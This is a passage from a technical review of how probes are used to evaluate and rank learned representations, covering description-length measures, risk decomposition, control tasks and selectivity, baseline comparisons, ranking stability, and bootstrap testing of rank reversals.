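|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CIFAR features | 3,395 | 261 |
| MNIST, pixels | 31,936 | 1,837 |
| MNIST, VAE | more than 31,936 | more than 1,705 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 237,967 | 2,765 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 474,838 | 7,070 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | more than 474,838 | more than 40,883 |

With 60 digits or 461 words, no representation had reached a loss of 0.1, so all the results are lower bounds. The measures therefore don't produce a winner until there is enough data to tell, whereas a benchmark that reports validation loss always does.

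The estimates are fairly coarse. For MNIST, Whitney and colleagues trained probes at 20 dataset sizes, each about 1.57 times the last, and reported the first size that met the target. Pixels could therefore need anywhere from about 20,400 to 31,936 labels to meet it. The order of pixels and the VAE by SDL is also uncertain, because the VAE's SDL is only a lower bound. The VAE's loss was still 0.03 above the target, and if it stayed there, the VAE's SDL would exceed that of pixels after about 4,400 more labels.

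Both measures depend on ε instead of the size of the evaluation dataset. If two loss-data curves cross, different values of ε can favour different representations. With ε set to 0.75 on MNIST, the VAE needs at most 60 labels and the other two need more, so it comes first instead of last. Whitney and colleagues consider it an advantage that ε is chosen explicitly. For an application, they suggest taking ε from the design requirements, such as 80% accuracy per frame for an object detector. For a research benchmark, they suggest training a large model on the raw inputs and using its validation loss as ε.

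*Data-Scarce, Multi-Granular, Multimodal*, a 2026 benchmark for clusters of genes that work together to make a compound, takes a similar approach with three target scores instead of one. The targets are the scores that a simple reference method reaches with 32, 64 and 128 labels. For each target, the benchmark divides the reference method's label count by the number of labels an encoder needs to match the score, so a ratio of two means that the encoder needs half as many labels. Reporting all three ratios would reveal a crossing within that range.

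The choice of probe is still open. L(φ, n) depends on the probe's architecture and training, which Whitney and colleagues acknowledge could make their measures less robust. They suggest combining several probes, perhaps by switching between them as the number of labels grows. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) uses this approach.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) object in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that SDL requires an effectively unlimited supply of data, and that its original version also requires the best achievable loss, which is usually unknown. (A chosen ε avoids the second problem.) Their alternative subtracts n times the final test loss from the description length, so it can be computed from an ordinary training run. But they designed it to measure how much a model learns from its training data, and it doesn't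 work for ranking representations. Its value is near zero both for a probe that learns nothing from a useless representation and for one that starts out almost perfect.

### Four sources of error

Loss-data curves show that a ranking changes but not why. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, split a linear probe's test error into four parts that add up to the total. They estimated all four for encoders pretrained on ImageNet, without further pretraining.

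| Part of the error | Cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | The architecture can't express the task | Training error of a supervised network with the same architecture |
| Usability | Pretraining left the classes hard to separate linearly | The probe's training error, minus the approximation error |
| Probe generalisation | The probe had a limited number of labels | Error on 50,000 training images withheld from the probe, minus the probe's training error |
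| Encoder generalisation | The encoder had a limited number of images | Test error, minus the error on those 50,000 images |

The method relies on the 50,000 withheld images, which were used to pretrain the encoder but not to train the probe. Any extra error on them must therefore come from the probe. The method attributes errors that appear only on the test set, which was not used to train either one, to the encoder.

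There is often a trade-off between usability and probe generalisation. A probe can't overfit a representation that is the same for every image, but it can't separate any classes either. If every image gets its own dimension, the probe can fit the training labels perfectly but learns nothing about new images. Real encoders fall between these extremes. Dubois and colleagues surveyed 169 of them and found that probe generalisation had replaced usability as the largest source of error.

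Representation width is one of the main influences on this trade-off, because a linear probe on a wider representation has more parameters. Among encoders that differed only in width, wider representations had lower usability error but higher probe generalisation error, and the two effects were about the same size.

The clearest case is a single encoder, a small vision transformer pretrained with MUGS. Dubois and colleagues probed both its last class token (384 numbers) and the class tokens of its last four blocks joined together (1,536 numbers). The table adds three other encoders from the survey. SwAV here is a ResNet-50 with four times the usual width, and MSN is a method that matches partly hidden images to complete ones. The first column is the probe's training error, which is the sum of approximation and usability error. All figures are percentages.

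| Encoder | Training error | Probe generalisation | Encoder generalisation | Test error, all labels | Test error, 3 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUGS, 384 numbers | 14.4 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 23.0 | 42.1 |
| MUGS, 1,536 numbers | 6.6 | 12.8 | 3.4 | 22.7 | 50.4 |
| SwAV, wide ResNet-50 | 0.2 | 19.9 | 3.7 | 23.8 | 63.1 |
| MSN, ViT-L | 5.1 | 12.6 | 8.0 | 25.7 | 37.3 |
| MAE, ViT-L | 9.8 | 12.5 | 3.4 | 25.7 | 69.4 |

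Using four class tokens instead of one cuts the training error by 7.8 points and raises the probe generalisation error by the same amount. The four-token version is 0.3 points ahead with all 1.28 million labels but 8.3 points behind with three labels per class. Caron and colleagues used all of ImageNet's labels when they found a gain from reading four layers of DINO, so they might have found a loss with only a few labels.

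Different encoders can also swap ranks when the number of labels changes. SwAV beats MSN by about two points with all the labels but loses by 26 points with three labels per class. In each of the five groups of encoders that Dubois and colleagues compared, the best encoder with all the labels was never the best with three per class. Across the whole survey, CLIP's ViT-L had the highest accuracy with all the labels (85.0%), while an MSN encoder had the highest with three per class (69.8%, compared with 62.9% for CLIP). MSN may have had an advantage because it was pretrained on ImageNet images, while CLIP was pretrained on captioned images from the web.

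Usability and probe generalisation do not always trade off against each other. Vision transformers had lower probe generalisation error than ResNets and were no less usable, and pretraining with more crops of each image mostly improved usability without harming generalisation.

### Predicting the order with fewer labels

Dubois and colleagues also used the four parts to predict a probe's error with fewer labels. For a probe trained on n labels, their formula is

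error(n) = approximation + encoder generalisation + (1 − w) × usability + (w × usability + probe generalisation) × (N/n)^α,

where N is the number of labels used to estimate the four parts. They fitted only two constants for all 169 encoders, w = 0.51 and α = 0.15. The formula explained 94% of the variance in results on label counts that they had left out of the fit.

The formula can still be badly wrong about a particular pair of encoders. MSN and MAE have the same test error with all the labels, the same ViT-L architecture and nearly the same probe generalisation error. With three labels per class, N/n is about 427, and the formula gives an error of 48% for MSN and 51% for MAE. The actual errors were 37% and 69%, so the formula predicted only about a tenth of the 32-point gap. Someone who expects to have few labels should therefore test encoders with few labels, which takes little computation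 because only the probe needs training.

The estimates also require the probe's training images to be among those used in pretraining, which rules out many practical cases. The usability figures apply only to linear probes, and a richer probe might remove much of that error. With ViT-B, MAE has a usability error of 20.4 points and DINO 6.7, while MAE's probe generalisation error is 2.5 points lower than DINO's. MAE's higher usability error fits its large gain from attentive probing on ImageNet, but those attentive probes were trained with all of ImageNet's labels. With three labels per class, MAE's error under a linear probe is 78%, compared with 41% for DINO, and an attentive probe would have to learn which parts of an image to use from the same 3,000 images.

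## Separating what the encoder supplies from what the probe learns

The main objection to large probes is that a high score may only show that the probe learned the task by itself. In the speech experiments, for example, the ECAPA-TDNN probe verified speakers better from plain spectrograms than the x-vector probe did from eight of the nine encoders.

### Control tasks and selectivity

To find out how much a probe can learn in this way, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give it a "control task" that the encoder can't have learned. Their main example starts from part-of-speech tagging, where the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The control task works as follows:

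1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw a random tag for each one, keeping the overall tag frequencies about the same. "Dog" might become an adverb.
3. Relabel the corpus so that every occurrence of a word has that word's random tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same probe on the same frozen representations to predict the random tags.
5. Subtract: selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags.

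The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can only do well by recognising each word and memorising its tag. These memorised tags still help on the test set because most test words also occur in the training set.

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on 39,832 English sentences, using ELMo's first context-dependent layer.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
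| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large MLP raised accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 on random ones, so the MLP's small advantage could come from memorising words. Cutting the MLP to 10 hidden units lowered accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points, so most of its capacity wasn't needed for tagging. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, didn't help. With a dropout rate of 0.4, the large MLP's selectivity fell slightly to 4.1.

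A larger probe is easier to justify on a harder task. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. In the control version, each word is randomly assigned one fixed rule: always choose itself, the first word or the last word. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with one learned matrix, got 89.0% on the real task with a selectivity of 6.6. (Their text gives 16.7, but their table shows that this is the figure with dropout.) An MLP with two hidden layers got 93.9% with a selectivity of 1.9. They accept that an MLP may be the right choice here, since a bilinear probe seems unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

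### Which layer of ELMo is better?

Representations can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Hewitt and Liang used part-of-speech tagging to compare ELMo's two context-dependent layers and an untrained network of the same general type that took ELMo's trained word vectors as input.

| Representation | Linear: accuracy (%) | Linear: selectivity | MLP: accuracy (%) | MLP: selectivity |
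|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With a linear probe, layer 1 is 0.6 points more accurate than layer 2, but layer 2 is 5.4 points more selective. Layer 2's lead comes entirely from its lower accuracy on the random tags, 65.2% compared with 71.2% for layer 1. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from layer 1, which is closer to the word vectors. A probe on layer 1 can identify a word and predict its usual tag, while a probe on layer 2 has to rely more on what ELMo encodes from the sentence.

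This matters most in the comparison with the untrained network. Layer 2 is only 0.3 points more accurate than that network with a linear probe, and slightly less accurate with an MLP. But layer 2's probes memorise words much less well, so they probably depend less on memorisation to reach about the same accuracy. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, and could suggest that layer 2 had learned nothing about parts of speech.

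Layer 1 is still a good choice for a working tagger, because it gives higher accuracy than layer 2 and recognising words is a valid way to tag them. Selectivity is more useful for explaining a score than for choosing an encoder.

Rankings by selectivity also depend on the probe. When the task is to find a word's grammatical parent, layer 1 is slightly more selective with a bilinear probe (6.7 vs. 6.2), but layer 2 is more selective with an MLP (1.4 vs. −1.0). Layer 1 is more accurate with both probes. Hewitt and Liang say that layer 2 is more selective with every probe, but the bilinear result in their table is an exception.

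### What a control task measures

Pimentel and colleagues, who argue for the strongest available probe, object that control tasks only penalise memorisation. The best predictor of the random tags is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for any new word. If 3% of test words were new and the most common tag covered 13% of those, the table would score 1 − 0.03 × 0.87 = 97.4%. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing ones that memorise badly. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorisation, because learning a language involves memorising words. They also point out that the random tags remove ambiguity, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one random tag.

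Memorisation also depends on training choices unrelated to the encoder. Hewitt and Liang raised selectivity on part-of-speech tagging by using fewer training sentences or the right amount of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A selectivity score, like an accuracy score, is therefore specific to the training set and penalty used.

Another problem is that the control score depends on more than the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) repeated the control task on GPT-2, both trained and with random weights. They tested two ordinary probes and prompting, which learns vectors to put before the sentence so that the frozen GPT-2 outputs the tag itself.

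| Accuracy (%) | Trained: real tags | Trained: random tags | Untrained: real tags | Untrained: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

All three methods score much lower on random tags with the untrained network than with the trained one. If random tags measured only the probe, each method would score about the same on both. The words should still be recoverable from the untrained network in principle, since Nikolaou and colleagues' proof also covers untrained transformers. The control score must therefore depend partly on how easily a probe can recognise words from the representation.

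The two checks also disagree about how much prompting learns by itself. It has the lowest selectivity on the trained network (19.8), which suggests that it learns the most. But on the untrained network it barely beats the 12.6% accuracy from always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least.

Zhu and Rudzicz defend control tasks by comparing them with an alternative from Pimentel and colleagues, the control function. This degrades the representation instead of the labels, for example by replacing BERT's vector for a word with a fastText vector that ignores the sentence. The probe's loss should rise by the amount of information that was removed. Zhu and Rudzicz show that the control task can estimate information in a similar way if it uses log loss instead of accuracy:

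control loss − real loss = I(T; R) + (probe's error on the control task − probe's error on the real task) + constant.

I(T; R) is the mutual information between the real label and the representation. If the probe fits both tasks equally well, the errors cancel. The derivation assumes the random labels are independent of the representation, but Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on it, because a vector that identifies a word also determines that word's random label.

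The experiments are also less reassuring than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. They ranked over 10,000 probe settings by selectivity and by the control function, and the two rankings had correlations of only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. With correlations this low, the two criteria would often pick different probes. Zhu and Rudzicz call the agreement high because the accuracy and log-loss versions of a single criterion correlate just as weakly (0.06 to 0.18).

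*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still recommends control tasks for checking probes. They are most informative when the random labels match a shortcut the probe could use. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) skips them in a study of letter counting because none of its test words appear in the training set, so memorising words can't help. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the possible shortcut is a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. *Refit the Probe* (2026) moves whole sequences of labels from one input to another, which preserves any pattern within each sequence.

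### The same probe for every baseline

A strong probe can still give a fair comparison if it is also used on the baselines. If the probe can learn the task by itself, it will also do well on a baseline, and the encoder's lead will shrink. Researchers can therefore see signs of this problem without testing the probe on random labels. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang's large MLP scores 97.3% on ELMo's first layer and 97.1% on the untrained network, so training the encoder seems to add only 0.2 points.

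*No Training Required* (2019), a study of sentence encoders with random weights, similarly recommends using the same classifier, settings and number of dimensions for every system. Pimentel and colleagues ran the same search over probes for fastText as for BERT. When the task was to label the grammatical relation between two words, BERT led in all eleven languages, which it had not done on parts of speech. Its lead was still at most 12% of the initial uncertainty about the label.

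Comparisons can be badly misleading when the two sides differ in more than the method being tested. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026) re-examined a method for adapting encoders of EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). By default, the released code probed a pretrained encoder for the baseline but adapted a randomly initialised one for the new method. In the replication, adapting the pretrained version of one encoder gave scores between 52.0 and 64.5 across runs, far below the reported 83.1.

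In his review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes comparisons with the most common label and with randomised encoders, as well as "skylines" that estimate the best achievable score. Different baselines rule out different explanations:

| Baseline | What it means if the baseline matches the encoder |
|---|---|
| Most common label | The probe has found nothing useful in the representation |
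| Raw input | The probe can do the task without an encoder |
| Simple features, such as word counts | A basic summary of the input is enough |
| Untrained encoder | The architecture is enough, and pretraining adds nothing that this probe can use |

A probe's score can look high but be only slightly better than the simplest baseline, which always gives the most common answer. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, logistic regression on GPT-2 got 81.2%, while that baseline gets 78.3%.

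Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, used two of the other baselines to test pretrained encoders of brain scans. Linear probes identified which of six centres a scan came from, scoring 0.948 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An untrained copy of the encoder scored 0.956, and the raw scan, shrunk to a 12 × 12 × 12 grid, scored about 0.95 with no encoder. So the differences between centres were already plain in the images, and pretraining did not create them. A small MLP scored within 0.02 of the linear probe in every case, so a larger probe wouldn't have changed the result.

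Rahbar also tested whether pretraining helps in predicting age, sex and autism diagnosis. A pretrained encoder led the untrained one by at least 0.05 in five of 30 comparisons on a single split of the data, but in only one when results were averaged over 50 random splits. But every encoder predicted these attributes weakly, so the test might have missed a real advantage.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, compared six EEG encoders with a simple baseline, the signal strength in five frequency bands. With linear probes, no encoder beat this baseline at recognising emotions or imagined movements. On one dataset of imagined movements, their own encoder had an AUC of 0.507, barely above chance, while the baseline reached 0.741. An early stage of the same encoder scored 0.708, so the later stages had made the information harder to use. For half of the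 models, an untrained version also matched or beat the pretrained one on sleep and emotion tasks.

Pretraining does help in other EEG results. On seven tasks in *EEGDash Corpus* (2026), linear probes averaged 0.333 on a pretrained encoder and 0.200 on its untrained version.

Training can matter even when an untrained encoder gives strong probe results. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) probed encoders of particle-detector data. An untrained encoder's gain over always guessing the most common class was larger than the further gain from training in all 16 comparisons with a linear probe, and in 14 of 16 with a nonlinear one. Training usually still improved the results. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), linear probes predicted drug-likeness almost equally well from a trained network (0.586) and an untrained one (0.581).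 Only the trained network could design good molecules, so the probe scores didn't reflect what it had learned.

"Untrained" baselines also differ in how much of the model is untrained. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network kept ELMo's trained word vectors and reached 96.3% with a linear probe. Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights, and logistic regression reached 38.8%. The studies differ in other ways too, but a baseline that keeps some trained parts can only test the value of training the rest.

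### Two studies from 2026

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) probed π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Their probes predicted how much of a task remained, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They tried a linear probe and MLPs with 32 to 1,024 hidden units, and trained each separately on real and shuffled labels. Even the widest MLPs did much better with real labels than with shuffled ones, which the researchers take as evidence that the representation itself contains information about task progress.

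This test is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's because Bhardwaj and colleagues shuffled the labels across individual moments. No rule connects the shuffled labels to new recordings, so no probe, however large, can predict them there. Any probe that learns the real task will therefore do better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones in validation data, even if it learned the task without help from the encoder. The same gap on the training data would show only that the probe couldn't memorise the shuffled labels.

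A linear probe on π0.5's representation had an R² of 0.81 on recordings unlike its training data, while one on the raw observations had an R² of about −2,628. Always predicting the average would give an R² of 0, so the second probe generalised very badly. We therefore learn little from this baseline about how well a properly regularised probe could do with the same inputs. Bhardwaj and colleagues also compared four models at different stages of training, but did not include an untrained one. The three trained on robot data did better than the general vision-language model they build on.

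Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, used a stronger comparison to test whether CLIP's text encoder keeps track of colours and spatial relations in captions. They trained probes on captions such as "a cup is on a table", then changed one word, for instance from "on" to "beneath", and checked whether the probe predicted the new relation. They scored the probes by accuracy minus chance. Their baseline was a bag of words, which records how often each word appears but not word order. They probed both CLIP's representations and the bag of words with logistic regression, and then with the same MLP, which had hidden layers of 256 and 128 units.

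| Input to the probe | Spatial: logistic | Spatial: MLP | Colour: logistic | Colour: MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 | 0.039 | 0.099 |
| CLIP, layer 6 | 0.107 | 0.165 | 0.025 | 0.074 |
| CLIP, layer 12 (last) | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.292 | 0.319 |
| Bag of words | 0.359 | 0.218 | 0.359 | 0.259 |

The MLP helps a lot with spatial relations in the early layers but very little in the last one. Garg and Shani conclude that CLIP's final representation keeps less information about spatial relations than a bag of words, and this holds with either probe.

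The MLP does worse than logistic regression on the bag of words, although it can express any linear classifier. It had only 1,196 labelled captions for the spatial task and used a fifth of them to decide when to stop training, so it probably had too little data for such sparse input. Using the same MLP for every input therefore isn't quite fair. Layer 2 nearly ties with the bag of words under the MLP (0.214 to 0.218), but it is far behind when each input uses whichever probe scores higher on it (0.214 to 0.359). It is fairer to give every input the same search over probes, as Pimentel and colleagues did.

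The colour results also reverse on the last layer, where CLIP trails the bag of words by 0.067 with logistic regression but leads by 0.060 with the MLP. This reversal may not be reliable, because the logistic gap was unusually wide on this split of the data and averaged only 0.02 over five splits. The reversal also comes mostly from the bag-of-words baseline doing worse with the MLP.

### Is the information present, or easy to use?

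Much of the disagreement about large probes comes from confusing whether information is present at all with whether pretraining made any difference. For the first question, the case for using the strongest probe holds, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) accepts that complex probes may be justified with proper controls. The baselines help answer the second.

To find out whether information is easy to use, researchers should fix the probe and the number of labels in advance, preferably matching what the eventual user will have. A larger probe would hide the difference they want to measure. Pimentel and colleagues say that when a linear probe does better on ELMo than on the untrained baseline, this shows only that the information may be more accessible in ELMo, not that the baseline lacks it. Voita and Titov use description length to try to measure how accessible information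 is.

The answers can also depend on which of the encoder's outputs the probe reads. Garg and Shani's logistic regression probe scored 0.930 out of a possible 0.938 on CLIP's vectors for the relation word, but averaged 0.070 on the vector that summarises the whole caption. CLIP therefore has the spatial relation in an easily usable form at the relation word, but an application that reads only the summary vector gets very little of it. The MLP's score of 0.086 on the summary vector suggests that most of the information has been lost there, though a stronger probe or more labels might recover some.

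## When the order holds, and how to test a change

Changing the probe often leaves a ranking almost unchanged. Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) tested this in *GENEB* on genomic models, which are encoders pretrained on DNA sequences. Their benchmark uses logistic regression to score 40 of these models on 100 classification tasks. To compare probes, they also trained an MLP with 256 hidden units for 11 models on 13 tasks, one from each of the benchmark's categories. Both probes took the same vector as input, the average of a model's outputs over the sequence. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

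The MLP raised the average score by only 0.011. The same models made up the top three and the top five under both probes, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.973. Only three of the 55 pairs swapped:

| Leader under the linear probe | Rival | Lead, linear | Lead, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENERATOR 1.2B | LucaOne | 0.006 | −0.005 |
| MutBERT | NT-v2 50M | 0.005 | −0.004 |
| GROVER | HyenaDNA | 0.039 | −0.002 |

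Each swap is between neighbours in the ranking, so the squared rank differences sum to 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/1,320 = 0.973. Ledneva and colleagues write that the top five positions are identical and that HyenaDNA keeps its rank, but with the MLP their scores put LucaOne second instead of third and HyenaDNA tenth instead of last. They give no intervals for these averages, and leads of 0.002 to 0.006 may well be noise.

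The two probes agreed less on individual tasks. The median correlation was 0.855, with a range from 0.982 for telling coding from non-coding DNA to −0.082 for recognising regulatory elements. Ledneva and colleagues attribute the negative value to the models' nearly equal scores on that task, which leave their order to chance. On one promoter task, the correlation was 0.391, and two unrelated rankings of 11 models would agree at least that well more than one time in ten. The 0.973 is therefore not a reliable guide to how well the probes agree on a single task.

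### Earlier checks in vision

A 2019 comparison of early self-supervised methods reached a similar conclusion about images. The researchers trained six convolutional architectures on four pretraining tasks, such as predicting a photograph's rotation. When they replaced the logistic regression probe with an MLP of 1,000 hidden units, accuracy improved only marginally and relative performance stayed mostly the same, so they judged the linear probe adequate. They showed this in a plot but did not calculate a rank correlation.

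Architecture affected their rankings much more. Predicting rotations gave better representations than predicting the relative position of two patches with RevNet50 (50.4% against 45.0%), but worse ones with a ResNet50 of the same nominal width (43.4% against 50.5%). The comparison also predates masked vision transformers, the encoders that later gained most from attentive probes.

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *RankMe*, ran a check that looks similar but answers a different question. RankMe predicts an encoder's accuracy without labels, from the number of dimensions its outputs effectively use. It takes the singular values of a matrix of outputs, which measure how far the outputs spread in each direction, divides them by their sum to get shares pₖ, and computes

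RankMe = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).

The score is 10 for ten equal singular values and near 1 when a single value dominates. In 110 training runs across five methods, runs with high scores generally had high linear accuracy. Garrido and colleagues found similar trends with a three-layer MLP on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, and with k-NN on ImageNet.

That supports RankMe as a predictor of accuracy under several probes. But two scatter plots can show the same upward trend even if many pairs of encoders change order from one to the other, so the check doesn't test whether the ranking stays the same across probes. Garrido and colleagues also advise against using RankMe to compare different pretraining methods, where most of the reversals in vision occur.

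### Does a ranking carry over to other datasets?

Encoders are rarely used on the dataset they were ranked on, so a ranking should also hold on new data. Marks and colleagues tested this with 26 ResNet-50 and ViT-B image encoders pretrained on ImageNet. They ranked the encoders on ImageNet by k-NN, by linear probing, and by fine-tuning on 100%, 10% or 1% of the labels. They then ranked them again on eleven other datasets, some with new categories, such as bird species, and others with ImageNet's categories in different styles.

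The linear probing ranking on ImageNet was the best overall predictor, with an average correlation of 0.85 with the rankings on other datasets, and k-NN was just behind at 0.84. Fine-tuning with all the labels did worse. On datasets with new categories, the k-NN ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the ImageNet ranking from k-NN, 0.95 with the one from linear probing and 0.62 with the one from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with 10% of the ImageNet labels predicted fine-tuning rankings on other datasets better than fine-tuning with all of them did, possibly because the other datasets were also small. With all the labels, the correlations were 0.73 for new categories and 0.61 for new styles.

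Marks and colleagues used the same typical settings for every encoder, so some encoders may have ranked low because the settings didn't suit them. They repeated runs for only one model per protocol and dataset, three times each.

Rankings were much less stable on medical images. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) ranked 15 encoders on one set of blood-cell images and again on images from other sources. With linear probes, the ranking on the first dataset had a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.38 with the ranking on the most different dataset. With probes that classify by distance, such as k-NN with a single neighbour, the correlation was 0.61 to 0.77. None was reliable on every dataset, and the correlation for one of them fell to 0.09 on another dataset.

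The linear probes scored between 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1 on the first dataset, which leaves little room to separate 15 encoders. This may be why their ranking carried over so badly. ImageNet is harder, and its scores are further apart.

### What seems to keep an order stable

Comparing these experiments suggests some conditions that favour a stable ranking. This is an inference, because none of the experiments varied the conditions one at a time.

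Large gaps between encoders help preserve their order because a new probe must close the gap before it can reverse the order. In GENEB, switching to the MLP changed scores by −0.009 to +0.052, so the 23 of 55 pairs with gaps above 0.061 could not have swapped places. Wide gaps may also have helped speech encoders keep their order on LibriSpeech. Averaging over many tasks probably helps too, since GENEB's average rankings agreed better across probes than the rankings on most of its single tasks.

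The order also seems more likely to hold when both probes read the same vector. In GENEB and the 2019 vision comparison, the MLP could gain only by combining the same numbers nonlinearly. Attentive probes on images could also use individual patches, and ECAPA-TDNN on speech could also use the order of sounds. Both produced larger reversals. But the order can change even with a shared input. In the XOR example, both probes read the same two bits, and that representation still moves from last place to joint first.

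Encoders of a similar design may also gain similar amounts from a larger probe. HyenaDNA, the only non-transformer among GENEB's 11 models, had a gain from the MLP nearly twice the next largest. Marks and colleagues found that DINO and MoCo v3 had higher fine-tuning accuracy, relative to their linear accuracy, on a vision transformer than on a ResNet. They conclude that architecture explains much of the gap that others had attributed to masked pretraining. But similar designs don't guarantee a stable order, since CoRe and its rival shared an architecture and a dataset and still swapped places in segmentation.

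### Testing a single reversal

Suppose encoder A leads encoder B under probe family F but trails under G. Write

D(F) = score(A, F) − score(B, F),

with higher scores being better, and define D(G) in the same way. A reversal requires D(F) to be above zero and D(G) to be below zero, so both differences need testing. Showing that they differ from each other is not enough. If A's lead drops from 5 points to −0.1, the new probe clearly helps B more, but A and B may simply be tied under it.

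Researchers should first train each probe several times with different random seeds. The seed sets the probe's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Logistic regression trained to convergence gives almost the same result with every seed, so each repeat should also draw a new set of labelled examples where possible. Researchers should use the same draws for every encoder.

In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) used three seeds to probe Mamba-130M, a language model that reads text in order and keeps a running summary, called its state. On CoLA, a task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, averaging the model's outputs over the sentence gave a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.253, and reading them at the end of every 32-token block gave 0.246. Both had a standard deviation of 0.005 across seeds. The standard error of the difference is √(0.005²/3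 + 0.005²/3) = 0.004, so the gap of 0.007 is less than two standard errors, which is too small to establish an order with three seeds.

Seeds leave out another source of chance, the choice of test examples. A paired bootstrap estimates its effect by resampling the test set:

1. Draw as many examples from the test set as it contains, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
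2. Calculate the scores of both encoders under both probes on this same draw.
3. Record D(F) and D(G).
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of each difference.

The evidence for a reversal is good if the whole interval for D(F) is above zero and the whole interval for D(G) is below it. If the test examples come in groups, such as frames from one video or recordings of one speaker, each draw should take whole groups. Otherwise the intervals will be too narrow.

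Using the same draw for both encoders matters because they tend to find the same examples hard. Suppose A classifies 750 of 1,000 test images correctly and B classifies 720. They are both right on 680, so A alone is right on 70 and B alone on 40. The paired standard error of A's 3-point lead is

√(70 + 40 − 30²/1,000) / 1,000 = 1.04 points,

which gives an interval of about 1 to 5 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent gives a standard error of 1.97 points and an interval from −0.9 to 6.9. The same results would then look inconclusive.

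Researchers can also use the bootstrap to get intervals for ranks, by ranking all the encoders in every draw and recording each one's position. If an encoder's rank runs from second to seventh, a fifth place under another probe isn't evidence that its rank has changed. The same method gives an interval for the correlation between two rankings. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video-language models, gives intervals for its Spearman correlations, though these compare a probe's predictions with the correct values instead of comparing encoders. It also treats differences in the fourth decimal place of its main score as noise.

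Someone who searches a long list for reversals will find some by chance. Twenty-six encoders make 325 pairs, and the most striking swap among them is likely to look larger than it is. The simplest protection is to check the swap on a fresh test set. Another option is a statistical correction such as the Nemenyi test, which compares average ranks over many datasets.

Multiple seeds and the bootstrap can show that one set of downloaded weights beats another under a given probe, but they don't measure the variation that comes from training the encoder. Showing that one pretraining method beats another also requires several encoders trained with each method.

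### Tuning the probe for each encoder

Repeating a badly tuned experiment gives the same wrong answer and makes it look more certain. Bad tuning often comes from differences in the scale of the encoders' outputs. If one encoder's outputs are 10 times larger than another's, the gradient for each weight of a linear probe is also 10 times larger, and each change in a weight has 10 times the effect on the score. Training then behaves as if the learning rate were 100 times higher, so a rate that suits one encoder can be far too high or too low for another.

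Caron and colleagues searched for the best learning rate separately for each model. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) instead rescaled each dimension to have a mean of zero and a variance of one across ImageNet, so that a single learning rate would work for all models. Marks and colleagues found that normalising made a large difference to SimSiam and MaskFeat but none to DINO, so leaving it out could be enough to reverse a ranking. The means and variances should be computed from the training data only, as in *Have I Seen Enough?*, to keep information about the test set out of the probe.

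Wagh and Singh probed Mamba with an MLP that began with LayerNorm, which rescales the numbers within each vector. Without LayerNorm, the gradients became unstable immediately. A score from that version would have reflected the failed training, and averaging over more seeds would not have fixed this.

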